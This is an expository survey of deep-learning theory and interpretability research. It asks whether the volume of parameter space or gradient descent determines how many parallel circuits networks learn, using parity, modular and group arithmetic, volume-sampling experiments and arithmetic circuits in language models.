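Limited room can reduce the number of parallel circuits a network keeps without reducing it to one. In *Survival of the Fittest Representation* (Ding, Guo and colleagues, 2024), networks learned to add modulo 59, which allows 29 frequencies, under strong weight decay. Only three to five frequencies survived, and more survived when the researchers used a longer vector to represent each number. Frequencies that started out strong were again more likely to survive. When Ding and colleagues removed all but one frequency, the network could no longer do the task. The loss was still high with two frequencies left and close to zero with three.

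*Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* (2024) proves that a wide enough network with one hidden layer uses every frequency when it separates right from wrong answers as widely as possible for a given size of weights. For adding two numbers modulo 113, the proof requires at least 448 neurons. In McCracken and colleagues' experiments, networks with one hidden layer and no trainable representation of the numbers learned about as many kinds of neuron as there are frequencies. Adding either a second layer or a trainable representation sharply reduced that number. The number of circuits therefore depends on the architecture, even when the task stays the same.

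Weight decay can favor either one circuit or several. As the theory of circuit efficiency showed, it should concentrate the computation in one circuit if a deep network contains several interchangeable ones. In *logits log odds and loss for parallel circuits*, Vaintrob describes the opposite effect on circuits that correct one another's mistakes. Once a network fits its training data, it can keep scaling up its logits until the gradients are too small for a new circuit to form. Weight decay penalizes large logits, so learning another circuit becomes the better way to lower the loss.

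### Parity, where no part helps alone

Parity is a clear test of what happens when volume favours a single circuit but its parts do not reduce the loss by themselves. The circuit is small. In the tree networks of Furman and colleagues, parity of n bits takes n − 1 nodes, each holding a table of eight numbers that computes XOR, so 40 bits take 312 numbers. *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories* (2026) gives a construction for k bits with a single hidden layer of k + 1 neurons. Each neuron detects whether the number of ones has reached a certain threshold, and the neurons' contributions to the output alternate in sign.

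Memorising the answers for all 40-bit inputs would take about a trillion lookups. If each number in the tree and each lookup halves the available volume, the parity circuit has more volume than the lookups once there are more than 312 training examples. A Bayesian learner would then choose parity and get the other trillion inputs right too.

Gradient descent does much worse when the learner has to discover which bits matter. Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017) explain why in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*. When the answers are written as +1 and −1, any two different parities are uncorrelated because they agree on exactly half of all inputs.

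Under squared error, the hidden parity h affects the gradient only through the average of h(x) times the slope of the network's output. This average measures how strongly the slope correlates with h. No function can correlate strongly with many uncorrelated functions at once, because its squared correlations with all of them add up to at most its own mean square. There are 2^d parities on d bits, so a typical one gets a tiny share of that total:

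Var(∇L) ≤ G² / 2^d.

The variance is over the choice of hidden parity, and G² bounds the mean squared slope of the network's output. When the target changes, the gradient typically changes by at most G/32,768 with 30 bits and by less than G/10^15 with 100 bits. This holds for every architecture and at every point in parameter space, so the gradient is almost the same whichever parity the network is supposed to learn. The bound follows from the lack of correlation alone, without any assumption about which computational problems are hard.

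How much the gradient can vary depends on the size of the hidden subset as well as the number of bits. There are only 2,016 ways to choose two bits out of 64, so the gradient can vary by up to G/45. With 4.4 billion ways to choose eight bits, the limit falls to about G/67,000, and for 32 bits it is less than a billionth of G. Gradient descent can therefore pick up small parities directly, but the gradient hardly changes with the choice of a large subset.

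Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer of 10d neurons, wide enough to represent any of the parities. Its accuracy after a fixed amount of training fell as d increased. At around 30 bits, it did no better than chance within any reasonable training time.

Whether this proves failure depends on what counts as gradient descent. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) points out that a small variance does not by itself prove that SGD cannot learn parity, since the right algorithm can reconstruct the parity from the gradients on a list of random inputs. Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, cite a result that SGD can train neural networks to solve parity in polynomial time. They also note that the formal proofs of failure add small errors to the gradients and hold only if those errors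 follow certain adversarial patterns. For ordinary networks, the evidence for failure is the small gradients and the failed experiments.

Another experiment by Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues shows how a useful part can fail to form because nothing rewards it. The network received k pictures, each of a straight line, and had to report whether the number of downward-sloping lines was even or odd. Telling which way one line slopes is easy for an image network but, as with any parity, knowing all the slopes except one gives no information about the answer. Training on the final answer alone was much slower than training that also rewarded the network for getting each slope right, and for larger k it made no progress.

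### Rewarding the steps in between

The same idea makes subset parity learnable, because the pairwise circuit for parity supplies the intermediate steps. *Chain Of Thought Compression* (2026) describes this circuit as a binary tree of two-bit parities. For 32 hidden bits, the tree has 31 steps on five levels. *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks* (2022) proves that a simple recurrent network can learn the parity in a polynomial number of updates if the training data include the answer to each step. Without these answers, its theorem requires an exponential number.

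Kim and Suzuki proved a stronger result for a one-layer transformer that writes down one step at a time. If training supplies the correct earlier steps, the network can learn the whole tree in a single gradient update. Suppose a step has to compute x_a × x_b, again with +1 and −1 as the values. Multiplying the correct answer by x_a and x_b then gives 1 for every training example. For a wrong pair of bits, the product is +1 about as often as −1, and its average over 100,000 examples is only about 0.003. The gradient therefore points clearly towards the right pair, and the network only has to find two bits at a time, however large the parity is.

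The experiments used 64-bit inputs with 8, 16 or 32 hidden bits. A network trained only on the final answer failed completely, although it had the same architecture and could take the same number of steps. When the network was rewarded for the intermediate steps but had to build on its own earlier answers, it improved on those steps. For 32 hidden bits, however, it never predicted the final parity better than chance, because early mistakes made the later steps wrong. It succeeded when training supplied the correct earlier steps, or when a filter blocked later steps until the earlier ones gave usable answers. With the filter, it learned the tree level by level.

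In the comments on *A circuit prior in NN-bayes*, Vaintrob discusses a related version he calls XOR "with advice", in which the network has to output every XOR in the tree at once. For four bits, the targets are the XOR of the first pair, of the second pair and of all four. Vaintrob said that no impossibility result rules out learning this with SGD and that training "just works" in practice. Methods that keep a network's internal features nearly fixed still need exponential time or data, because they cannot build one XOR out of another.

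In the same comment, Vaintrob reported early results from a collaborator, Sergey, who had trained deep networks on parities of up to 16 bits. With 16 bits, the networks clearly learned the 4-bit and 8-bit XORs in early layers and then combined them. With eight bits, the first layer already showed some signs of the full parity. Vaintrob called this difference weird. The limit on the gradient may explain part of it. Eight bits have only 256 parities, so the gradient can vary by up to G/16 between them, and a network could learn part of the full parity directly. On 16 bits the limit is G/256, which gives learning through smaller XORs a greater relative advantage.

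A task can also contain its own intermediate rewards. With bits written as ±1, the function

x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃

includes the parity of three bits, but also two simpler terms that lead up to it. A network can first learn that x₁ matters, then find x₂ by looking for something that combines with x₁, and then find x₃. A function has the merged-staircase property if one can order its terms so that each adds at most one new bit. The term x₁x₂x₃ alone does not have this property, because it introduces three bits at once.

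*The merged-staircase property* (2022) studies very wide networks with one hidden layer and targets that depend on a fixed number of the d input bits. It proves that the property is necessary, and nearly sufficient, for SGD to learn such a target from a number of examples proportional to d. It also conjectures that when some term introduces l new bits at once (a leap of l), the number of examples needed grows as d log d for a leap of two and roughly as d^(l/2) for larger leaps. With 1,000 input bits, and ignoring constants, that would be about 7,000 examples for a leap of two, a million for a leap of four and 10^15 for a leap of ten.

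Circuit size gives the opposite ranking. The staircase function is harder to compute than its last term, since it contains that term and two others, but it is easier to learn. XOR with advice requires more outputs than plain parity, but its leap is only two, however many bits there are, because new bits enter only at the bottom of the tree. *Algorithmic Separation between Constant-Depth and Logarithmic-Depth Neural Networks* (2026) extends the idea to hierarchical staircase functions, which deeper networks can build up over many levels by combining a limited number of earlier results at a time.

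Knowing which parts a circuit needs can help in planning the training. In a controlled setting, *Easing Optimization Paths* (2025) uses an analysis of circuits to choose the order of a network's training examples.

### Cheap Solomonoff induction or learnability

In 2024, Lucius Bushnaq, Kaarel Hänni and Dmitry Vaintrob argued about how much of this a volume-based theory can leave out. Their discussion, *deep learning is cheap solomonoff induction*, began with Bushnaq's slides for an internal talk. In them, he extended the padded-tape argument from programs to parameter settings and concluded that training a large network is a low-compute approximation to Solomonoff induction.

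Hänni objected that local search misses simple ideas. For example, evolution, which improves designs by small changes, has difficulty producing the wheel. His example from machine learning was subset parity, which linear algebra solves easily. He argued that people invent concepts by thinking about what concept they need.

Bushnaq replied that small steps can add up to a search that does not look local. What a learner already knows affects which problem it works on next. Someone designing a car might first imagine wheels that turn without an engine, find a design that works under that assumption, and return to the real problem from a better starting point. In the terms of the parity experiments, such a learner supplies its own intermediate targets. Ordinary training on parity does not do this, but a more capable system might.

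Vaintrob made the strongest claim against the volume account. He said that what SGD can find, and not the Bayesian prior, "is what explains modularity in particular", where modularity means that a network divides its work among separate parts. In his view, training favors the most efficient change to the network's current solution, whereas on the volume account it favors the most efficient solution overall. He argued that a "learning story" has to connect a typical starting point to the final algorithm. He concluded that in interesting real-world cases, the solution with the most Bayesian weight cannot be learned.

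Bushnaq did not dispute the importance of findability, so the remaining disagreement was about how useful the volume account is as a first approximation.

Parity supports Vaintrob's view that volume cannot predict what training finds, but it is weaker evidence about modularity. Gradient descent finds a solution only with intermediate rewards, and that solution is a deep tree of XORs in which later parts depend on earlier ones. Removing one early XOR spoils the answer, so the XORs are not circuits that each work alone, even though the network earned a reward for learning each one. Intermediate rewards can therefore lead gradient descent to one large circuit as well as to several small ones.

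Vaintrob also allowed that the final solution may look nothing like the first. Gradient descent can edit a highly modular but poor algorithm into a better, less parallel one. A network that could already process language and logic might even learn parity indirectly. Each change along the way must lower the total loss, including any penalty from weight decay. Editing also takes time, because a network that fits its data well has small gradients. A single circuit that training would never find from scratch could therefore appear late in a long run, while a shorter run would stop at the modular version. The discussion includes no measured example of such an edit.

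Hänni also questioned whether Bayesian networks generalise well. In a comment on the discussion, *some afaik-open problems relating to bridging parametrized bayes with sth like solomonoff*, he roughly calculated that Bayesian learning in an infinitely wide network with a standard random starting distribution amounts to fitting a weighted sum of parities, with weights that depend only on how many bits each parity uses. Such a network would not learn intermediate results and so could not behave like a deep Boolean circuit. Hänni warned that the calculation might be wrong. If it is right, a preference for small circuits depends on the starting distribution and the architecture, and proponents of the volume account need to specify which ones produce it.

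### Groups and sums of weak circuits

The main example of modularity in the exchange was group multiplication, which Vaintrob was studying with Louis Jaburi and others. Hänni summarised their picture as a prior over small circuits. In this account, training draws circuits from the prior, and the network outputs their weighted sum. Each circuit maps both inputs to some small algebraic object, multiplies them there and maps the result back. A single circuit is only somewhat better than random at finding the right answer, but the signal exceeds the noise when enough circuits are added together.

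The sign of a permutation is a simple example. Each of the 120 ways to rearrange five objects is even or odd, depending on whether it takes an even or odd number of swaps. A circuit that tracks only this can compute whether the combination of two rearrangements is even or odd, which leaves 60 possible answers. Guessing among them is right one time in 60, compared with one in 120 when guessing among all 120.

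Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found this circuit, which needs only two neurons, in networks with one hidden layer that had learned to combine rearrangements of five objects. The other circuits were larger. One uses a four-dimensional representation that moves five evenly spaced vectors in the same way that the rearrangement moves the five objects, and it has at least one neuron for each of the 25 ordered pairs of vectors. Each trained network contained several such circuits and approximately added their outputs.

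Some of these circuits are stronger than Hänni's summary suggests. Wu and colleagues proved that, for certain representations, the circuit scores the right answer highest for every pair of inputs. Such a circuit could do the whole task alone, and the others would only increase the right answer's lead. Removing one circuit from a network with several of these might change its loss but not its accuracy.

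The researchers also tested how much of each network their account explained. They turned the account into a program that calculates a guaranteed minimum accuracy from the weights, three times faster than checking every input. This minimum was at least 95 per cent for 45 per cent of the networks. The account is therefore close to complete for many of the networks, but it may leave something out in the rest.

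Hänni saw a resemblance to Solomonoff induction, which also runs many programs and combines their predictions instead of using only the simplest one. He added that the circuits are probably not independent draws, since training should select ones that cover each other's weaknesses. A more basic difference is that Solomonoff induction averages over many complete explanations of the data and drops any program that makes a wrong prediction, whereas a group network adds up partial explanations inside one set of parameters and keeps circuits, such as the sign circuit, that can never determine the answer alone. A Bayesian learner could likewise average over many networks that each contained a single circuit, so one could not tell from the average how any one network divides its work.

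Finding several circuits in a group network also does not prove that learnability is the cause. Vaintrob described the learned solutions as more modular than the optimal ones, but nobody in the exchange said how many parameters an optimal solution would fix. In the modular-addition example above, the freedom to choose among frequencies was worth about 22 parameters, and a one-frequency solution needed very precise weights. Volume could therefore favour several circuits on the group task too.

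*Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives stronger evidence for the role of training by analysing it mathematically. It studies networks with one hidden layer that train on a group's complete multiplication table. While the outputs are still small, each neuron develops almost independently of the others. The paper proves that a neuron with random starting weights almost surely ends up with a single irreducible representation and its mirror image. For groups in which order does not matter, as in addition, the neurons spread evenly over all the representations except the trivial one, which treats all elements alike. Such a network contains many circuits because its neurons learn their representations separately, and each can lower the loss on its own.

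Neurons do not always learn the representation that is best for them. In He and colleagues' analysis, a neuron can reach a higher value of the quantity that training increases if it learns a low-dimensional representation. But when they trained networks on the rearrangements of four objects, more neurons learned higher-dimensional representations than lower-dimensional ones. Higher-dimensional representations have more coordinates, so they start out stronger in the random initial weights, and training amplifies that lead.

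Marchetti and colleagues derived the opposite tendency for networks that start with weights close to zero. These networks should learn low-dimensional representations first, but the preference is slight when there are only two elements to combine and becomes pronounced only in longer sequences.

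## Testing whether volume or gradient descent picks the solution (2022–2026)

The studies of group networks followed training to see how it shapes a solution. Researchers can also study networks found without gradient descent. In guess and check, for example, they sample networks with random weights, keep only those that fit the training data, and test them on new examples. Any success on the new examples must come from the architecture and the distribution of the random weights.

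According to the volume hypothesis, parameters that generalise well fill most of the volume of parameters that fit the training data, so almost any method of fitting the data would find them. Networks picked at random from those that fit the data should therefore do about as well as trained networks.

### Guess and check

*Loss Landscapes Are All You Need* (Chiang et al., 2022) proposed the hypothesis and supported it with guess-and-check experiments on small image tasks. *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (Peleg and Hein, 2024) repeated the comparison and reached a different conclusion.

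Chiang and colleagues drew every weight uniformly between −1 and 1, both for the random networks and for the starting point of SGD. Peleg and Hein tested this setup on handwritten 0s and 7s, with 16 training images and 2,000 networks for each method. Average test accuracy was almost equal, at 83.6 per cent for SGD and 82.8 per cent for guess and check. But such large weights produce large logits, so the gradient nearly vanishes as soon as a network classifies every training image correctly. SGD then stops with some images barely on the correct side of the boundary between the classes.

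When Peleg and Hein started SGD from weights on the standard scale, its accuracy rose to 96.3 per cent. Guess and check did not improve, because multiplying a layer of their ReLU networks by a constant changes the size of the logits but not which one is larger. Peleg and Hein also started SGD from random networks that already fitted the data, and almost all of these improved. The networks that SGD reaches must therefore fill only a small part of the parameter volume that fits the data.

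Volume still mattered a good deal in this experiment. A random network that fit 16 images classified about 83 per cent of the test images correctly, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. SGD added about another 13 points.

Chiang and colleagues had also reported that guess and check works better in wider networks, but this result depends on how the networks are compared. Larger weights alone can lower the loss, so Chiang and colleagues divided each network's output by the product of its layers' norms. Peleg and Hein objected that a wider layer can have a larger norm even if it doesn't stretch its input more. A layer that copies 100 numbers has a norm of 10, and one that copies 400 has a norm of 20, though neither stretches its input. Peleg and Hein instead divided each network's output by its steepest slope that they found at any training or test image.

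Among random networks with the same normalised loss, wider networks were more accurate under Chiang and colleagues' measure and less accurate under Peleg and Hein's. Without normalisation, width barely affected the average accuracy of guess and check or the chance that a random network fitted the data. SGD did better in wider networks. Adding layers made guess and check worse, while SGD either got worse too or stayed about the same.

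These results cover only two-class tasks with at most 32 training images, because guessing quickly becomes too slow as images are added. For comparison, labeling 32 images by coin toss would get them all right about once in 4.3 billion attempts, and each additional image doubles the number of attempts needed.

### Measuring volumes too small to hit

Physicists have a similar problem when they estimate how many arrangements of atoms have a certain energy, because random sampling would almost never find the rare ones. They run a simulation that moves randomly between arrangements, and push it away from energies it has already visited often. The push needed to make it visit every energy equally often shows how common each energy is.

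Zhang (2022), in *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network*, applied this idea to a small network that classified points on spirals. The states with the most volume at zero training error had very high test accuracy, and this accuracy increased with depth. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability* (published in *npj Artificial Intelligence* in 2026), extended the approach to four tasks, including image recognition and language modelling. They moved a network's parameters like particles in a molecular simulation.

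In many of the models tested, the networks with the most volume at low training loss did as well as or better than those trained by SGD. Their advantage was larger in narrow networks, and in one task it disappeared once the network was wide enough.

Pakman and colleagues thought the amount of training data might explain why these results conflicted with Peleg and Hein's. They compared sampling with gradient descent on 30, 300 and 600 images in ten classes, too many for guess and check. To make volume easier to measure, they allowed each weight only two values, +1 and −1, so that they could count settings of the weights. Their base model has one convolutional layer, two further layers and 75,958 parameters, so it has 2^75,958 possible settings, a number with almost 23,000 digits.

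Let g(A, Q) be the number of settings that get A training images and Q test images right. Pakman and colleagues estimated it with the Wang-Landau algorithm, a method from 2001. It begins with the guess that g is 1 for every pair of accuracies and then takes a random walk through the settings:

1. Flip a few weights at random, usually between three and nine, and work out the new accuracies A′ and Q′.
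2. Accept the change with probability min(1, g(A, Q)/g(A′, Q′)), using the current estimates of g. Otherwise, go back to the old weights.
3. Multiply the estimate of g for the walk's current pair of accuracies by a factor f, which starts at e ≈ 2.718, and add one to the number of visits to that pair.
4. Once the walk has visited all the pairs about equally often, reset the visit counts to zero and replace f with its square root.

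A small example shows why even visits mean the estimates are right. Suppose 999 of 1,000 settings have one pair of accuracies, the last has another, and each proposal picks a setting at random. With correct estimates, the walk accepts every proposal to enter the rare setting, but these make up only one proposal in 1,000. From the rare setting, 999 proposals in 1,000 lead back, but the walk accepts only one in 999 of them. The chance of crossing is therefore 1 in 1,000 per step from either side, so the walk spends half its time on each. If the estimate for the rare setting were too low, the walk would stay there longer, and step 3 would raise the estimate.

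The corrections get finer as f approaches 1. Pakman and colleagues stopped after taking the square root of f about 17 times. They considered only settings with at most five training mistakes and test accuracy within a ten-point range around the most common value. They split this range into overlapping parts that four or six walks explored in parallel, occasionally exchanging networks. The longest run still took 645 hours.

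### A gap that narrows but does not close

The number of settings that fitted all the training images fell steeply on either side of the most common test accuracy, so a random draw from those settings would almost certainly have an accuracy close to that peak. The next table compares the peak with gradient descent for the base model on MNIST. Pakman and colleagues ran gradient descent using a method that keeps a continuous copy of each weight but uses only its sign to compute the output.

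| Training images | Random sampling | Gradient descent | Gap in points | Sampling's errors for each gradient-descent error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 | 1.7 |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 | 2.0 |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 | 2.2 |

The gap was also smaller at 600 images than at 30 in a deeper model, in a wider one, and for all three models on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothes. At 600 images, the six gaps still ranged from 5.4 to 13.5 points. The gap did not shrink at every step, but widened in the deeper model on MNIST from 8.3 points at 300 images to 12.6 at 600.

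The result looks less favourable to volume in the last column of the table. Both methods improve with more data, which limits how far apart they can be as they approach 100 per cent. Measured by errors, gradient descent's relative advantage was larger at 600 images than at 30 for all three models on MNIST, but smaller for all three on Fashion-MNIST. In all six cases, random sampling with 600 images did worse than gradient descent with 300.

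The size of the gap also depends on the kind of gradient descent. The figures in the table come from training on all the images at every step. SGD with small batches reached only 81.7 per cent on the base model with 600 images, which cuts the gap from 13.5 points to 6.7. The two kinds of gradient descent therefore differed by about as much as SGD and sampling did.

The amount of data could explain the earlier conflict, since Yang and colleagues used larger training sets than Peleg and Hein. But sampling was still behind in all six cases at 600 images, so this explanation works only if more data would close the gap. The networks also differed, as Pakman and colleagues allowed only two values for each weight. Network size may matter too, because the advantage Yang and colleagues found faded with width. But in Pakman and colleagues' tests, doubling the hidden layer slightly raised sampling's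 accuracy in five of six comparisons.

### A proof that width can defeat sampling

Width has a clearer effect in matrix factorisation, a simplified model of a network. Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, studied the problem of recovering a hidden matrix from a limited number of measurements, each a weighted sum of its entries. In their experiments, the matrix was five by five and the learner received 15 measurements, too few to determine 25 independent entries. But the hidden matrix had rank one, meaning that all its rows are multiples of a single row. Nine numbers are enough to specify such a matrix, so a learner that favours low rank can succeed.

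The learner represents its answer as a product of matrices,

W = W_d ⋯ W₂W₁,

sometimes with a nonlinear function between them. The number of matrices, d, is the network's depth, and the size of the inner ones, k, is its width. With two matrices, each entry of W is a sum of k products of random weights. As k grows, the entries behave more and more like independent draws from a bell curve, with no preference for low rank. Fitting the 15 measured combinations then gives no information about the ten independent combinations that remain.

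Alexander and colleagues proved that in this limit, guess and check generalises no better than a random matrix drawn without looking at the data. For Gaussian weights, its advantage over chance is at most proportional to 1/√k. An earlier theorem shows that gradient descent recovers the matrix when there are two layers, no nonlinear function, very small starting weights and suitable measurements. Together, the two theorems give the first proven case in which the volume hypothesis fails and gradient descent succeeds.

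The result for depth is the opposite. Each random matrix in a long product stretches some directions more than others, and these differences compound. If every layer stretched one direction 1.5 times as much as any other, ten layers would stretch it about 58 times as much. A deep product is therefore usually close to a matrix of rank one. Alexander and colleagues proved that guess and check fails to generalise with probability at most proportional to 1/d when the hidden matrix has rank one and there is no nonlinear function.

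Peleg and Hein had found that depth made random image classifiers worse. The depth theorem need not conflict with this, because it assumes exactly the kind of target that deep products are biased toward, and images of digits may not match a deep network's bias as well. The two theorems also use different starting distributions, since only the depth theorem rescales the product to a fixed size. The width theorem holds the permitted training loss fixed as the network grows, so it leaves open whether guess and check could work at any given width under a stricter limit.

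Madhow and Wang (2026) prove in *Deep lifts* that a random ReLU network that fits the data generalises when a much smaller network can explain the data, although their guarantee weakens as width increases. Hänni's rough calculation also suggested that sampling learns less structure in very wide networks. This doesn't rule out a strong effect of volume at ordinary widths, but it does mean that whether the volume hypothesis holds can depend on the architecture.

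### The volume around one network

Guess and check and the Wang-Landau method both deal with the total volume of all networks that reach certain accuracies. Another group of methods estimates the volume around a single trained network. Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, started from the trained parameters and moved in a random direction until the training loss passed a threshold, usually 0.1. They repeated this for 500 directions. If r is the distance travelled and n the number of parameters, the volume is approximately

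V ≈ V_ball × average of rⁿ,

where V_ball is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in n dimensions.

The estimate is fragile because r is raised to the power n. In a network with 10,000 parameters, a direction in which r is 1 per cent longer counts about 10^43 times as much, so the longest direction in the sample almost entirely determines the estimate. The method also misses any part of the region that a straight line from the trained network cannot reach without leaving the region. The true volume is often infinite, because doubling the weights of one layer of a ReLU network and halving those of the next does not change its output.

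Scherlis and Belrose (2025) addressed some of these problems in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*. According to Fan and colleagues, they chose directions more carefully and weighted each point by its probability under the distribution of starting weights. The result is always finite and estimates the prior probability of the region around the trained network, which is the chance that a random starting point already lies there.

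Researchers have used local volumes to study why training avoids bad solutions. They train a "poisoned" network on the usual examples plus some with wrong labels, so that it fits the usual examples but generalises badly. Fan and colleagues report that poisoned networks had much smaller volumes than ordinary ones in earlier studies, including Scherlis and Belrose's. They found the same on MNIST and on the CIFAR-10 photographs. These results agree with the volume hypothesis.

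Fan and colleagues then replaced the mislabelled examples with more correct ones. A network trained on all 60,000 MNIST images reached a test accuracy of 97.7 per cent, while one trained on 60 images reached 67.5 per cent. Both fitted the 60 images, so the researchers could compare their volumes on that set. The network trained on all 60,000 images had the smaller volume. Small volumes are associated with sharp minima, where the loss rises quickly in many directions, and researchers have often assumed that sharp minima generalise badly.

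The volume hypothesis can explain this result, because the region around the better network is too small to find with 60 images. More data shrinks both this region and the one around the poorer network, but the poorer network's region shrinks faster and eventually disappears. On the image tasks, networks trained at each dataset size had larger volumes than those trained on larger datasets.

In modular arithmetic, this pattern broke down. With enough training data, the trained network sometimes had less volume around it than networks trained on more data. During grokking, the volume around the network fell steadily as its test accuracy rose. Yet Zhang and colleagues, who compared grokking with glass, had found that general solutions fill most of the volume at low training loss. Both findings can be true if general solutions occupy many small regions, as Fan and colleagues suggest. The choice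 of frequencies would add to the number of regions, since there are 1.7 million ways to choose five of the 48 frequencies available for addition modulo 97. But memorised solutions also come in many versions, and nobody has counted the regions of either kind.

### Counting circuits instead of correct answers

The sampling experiments compare accuracies, and the local estimates compare volumes. Like the earlier comparisons of the labels that networks give, they don't measure how many circuits a network contains. Sampling and gradient descent could reach different accuracies with the same number of circuits, because gradient descent might build a cleaner version of the same circuit.

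*The Grokked Illusion* (Zhang, Chan and colleagues, 2026) came closer by examining the weights. It compared a transformer sampled by volume with one trained with AdamW, both of which added perfectly modulo 67. After both had also memorised 500 random examples, the sampled network still got about 95 per cent of unseen sums right, while the trained one fell to about 75 per cent. The paper also compared the effective rank of each weight matrix, which is roughly the number of independent directions it uses. In the first layer after attention, the effective rank was 116 for the sampled network and 48 for the trained one. In one of the attention matrices, it was 97 and 2 respectively.

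Effective rank does not measure the number of circuits, so this difference does not show that one kind of network has more circuits than the other. In a network sampled by volume, every parameter that does not matter has a random value, and random values give a matrix high rank. The researchers trained their networks using AdamW with weight decay, which removes much of this randomness. A sampled network with a single circuit could therefore have a higher effective rank than a trained network with five.

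The same task would allow a proper count of circuits, because researchers know what its circuits look like. An experimenter could sample several dozen networks in independent runs and train as many by gradient descent, some of them without weight decay. The two groups would be matched for weight norm, training loss and test accuracy. Addition modulo 67 has 33 distinct frequencies. For each one, the experimenter would measure how strongly the logits follow the wave cos(2πk(a + b − c)/67), then subtract that wave and see how much the loss rises. They would also keep only that wave and check whether the loss falls below 4.20, the loss from guessing. A frequency that passes both checks lowers the loss by itself and contributes to the full network. Deleting the neurons that produce it would show whether they serve that frequency alone.

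If sampled and trained networks used similar numbers of frequencies, volume would be enough to explain the number of circuits on this task. A clear difference would mean that the training path also affects that number. With the invented figures used earlier (ten fixed parameters per frequency, each with even odds), going from five frequencies to six multiplies the number of sets of frequencies by 4.7 but divides the volume of each set by 1,024. Sampled networks should then use about as few frequencies as the required loss allows, unless an extra one greatly relaxes the precision that the others need. Gradient descent might keep more, because several frequencies can grow at once.

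Volume and gradient descent might still favour the same solution on this task for different reasons. A more decisive experiment would use a task on which they should favour different solutions. Suppose an input contains three clue bits, each of which independently matches the label 90 per cent of the time, and six other bits whose parity always equals the label. A majority vote among the clues is right 97.2 per cent of the time, so with 600 training examples, a network that uses the vote has to memorise about 17 exceptions. If memorising an exception and fixing a parameter each halve the available volume, sampling should find the parity circuit more often than the clue circuits as long as it fixes fewer than about 17 more parameters than they do. Gradient descent should learn the clues first, because each one lowers the loss by itself.

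The Wang-Landau method could measure the volume of each solution if Q were the accuracy on inputs where the majority of the clues disagrees with the parity, rather than overall test accuracy. A network that computes the parity gets all of these inputs right, and one that follows the clues gets them all wrong, so g(A, Q) would separate the two volumes. Scrambling the parity bits, and then each clue, would show which of them a trained network uses.

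Gradient descent may still learn the parity when there are only six parity bits. If so, the experimenter could add more bits, along with enough training examples to keep the parity circuit's volume larger than that of the small circuits together. If sampled networks then computed the parity while trained ones combined the clues, the path of training would have led to several small circuits even though a single circuit had more volume. Starting gradient descent from a sampled parity network, as Peleg and Hein did with their random classifiers, would show whether training moves away from the single circuit or just fails to find it.

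## What has been found inside language models (2024–2026)

Nobody can compare a language model with networks sampled by volume, because random parameters have no realistic chance of producing sensible text. Researchers can still examine the solutions that training produced, and they have studied arithmetic in particular detail. A model could do arithmetic by memorising answers, combining many partial rules or following a single procedure such as column addition.

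### Sums from partial rules

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) studied how four language models, the largest with 70 billion parameters, complete prompts such as "226 − 68 =". The researchers replaced each component's output in turn with its output on a different sum and measured how much the answer changed. In Llama 3 8B, a few attention heads copied the numbers and the operator to the last position, and neurons in the second half of the network worked out the answer. This circuit kept 96 per cent of the model's performance when the researchers held everything outside it at its average value. About 200 neurons (1.5 per cent) in each of the later layers were enough to work out the answer.

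Most of these neurons respond to a simple pattern. One fires when the result of a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and raises the logits of the numbers in that range. Others respond to patterns such as an even first number. The researchers matched 91 per cent of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to patterns of this kind. No single neuron picks out 158 as the answer to 226 − 68, but each neuron whose pattern applies raises the logit of 158 slightly. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics".

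Deleting all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy on the prompts where that rule applied by an average of 29 points, from 95 per cent. The other rules still supported the right answer, as they would in a voting network. Prompts the model got wrong had more applicable neurons than prompts it got right, so its mistakes did not come from a shortage of rules, but the neurons' combined support for the right answer was slightly weaker on the prompts it got wrong.

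A rule that raises the right answer's logit lowers the loss on its own, so the bag of heuristics is close to a factorised solution. The match is imperfect because some neurons respond to only one of the two numbers and pass the information to later neurons. The researchers also chose the categories by eye, and a search for simple patterns in single neurons could miss a larger procedure that the neurons carry out together.

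In 2025, Anthropic's researchers traced how their company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path through the network combines a number near 36 with a number near 60 to get a sum near 92. A parallel path uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, to look up the last digit of the sum, 5. The network combines the two results to get 95.

Each path lowers the loss by itself, so gradient descent could learn either one first. Suppose the answer could be any whole number from 0 to 199. Guessing among them gives a loss of ln 200 ≈ 5.3. Knowing only the last digit leaves 20 candidates and a loss of 3.0, while knowing only the right block of ten leaves 10 candidates and a loss of 2.3. Knowing both leaves one candidate and a loss of zero. But neither path can reliably find the answer alone, so someone who deleted one and measured only accuracy might conclude that the two formed a single circuit.

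### One adder for many tasks

Language models also reuse circuits. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which month comes six months after August. The model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 into February, even though it represents the months in a circle and could have counted around that circle instead. The same 28 neurons, about 0.2 per cent of those in layer 18, do the adding in all the tasks the researchers studied.

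The neurons in this shared adder form separate clusters that work in parallel, each adding with a different period, such as 2, 5 or 10. For 6 + 8, the clusters compute the sum as 0 modulo 2, 4 modulo 5 and 4 modulo 10. The model also represents numbers modulo 100, which would make the shorter periods unnecessary if that representation were exact. The interpretability company Goodfire suggests in *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, its account of the same research, that the representation is imprecise and that the period of 2 helps to tell 17 from 16 and 18. The frequencies in small networks trained on modular addition correct one another in a similar way.

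The researchers could change the month the model predicted by changing the adder's output, but they had to make the signals many times stronger than normal. Goodfire calls the account incomplete.

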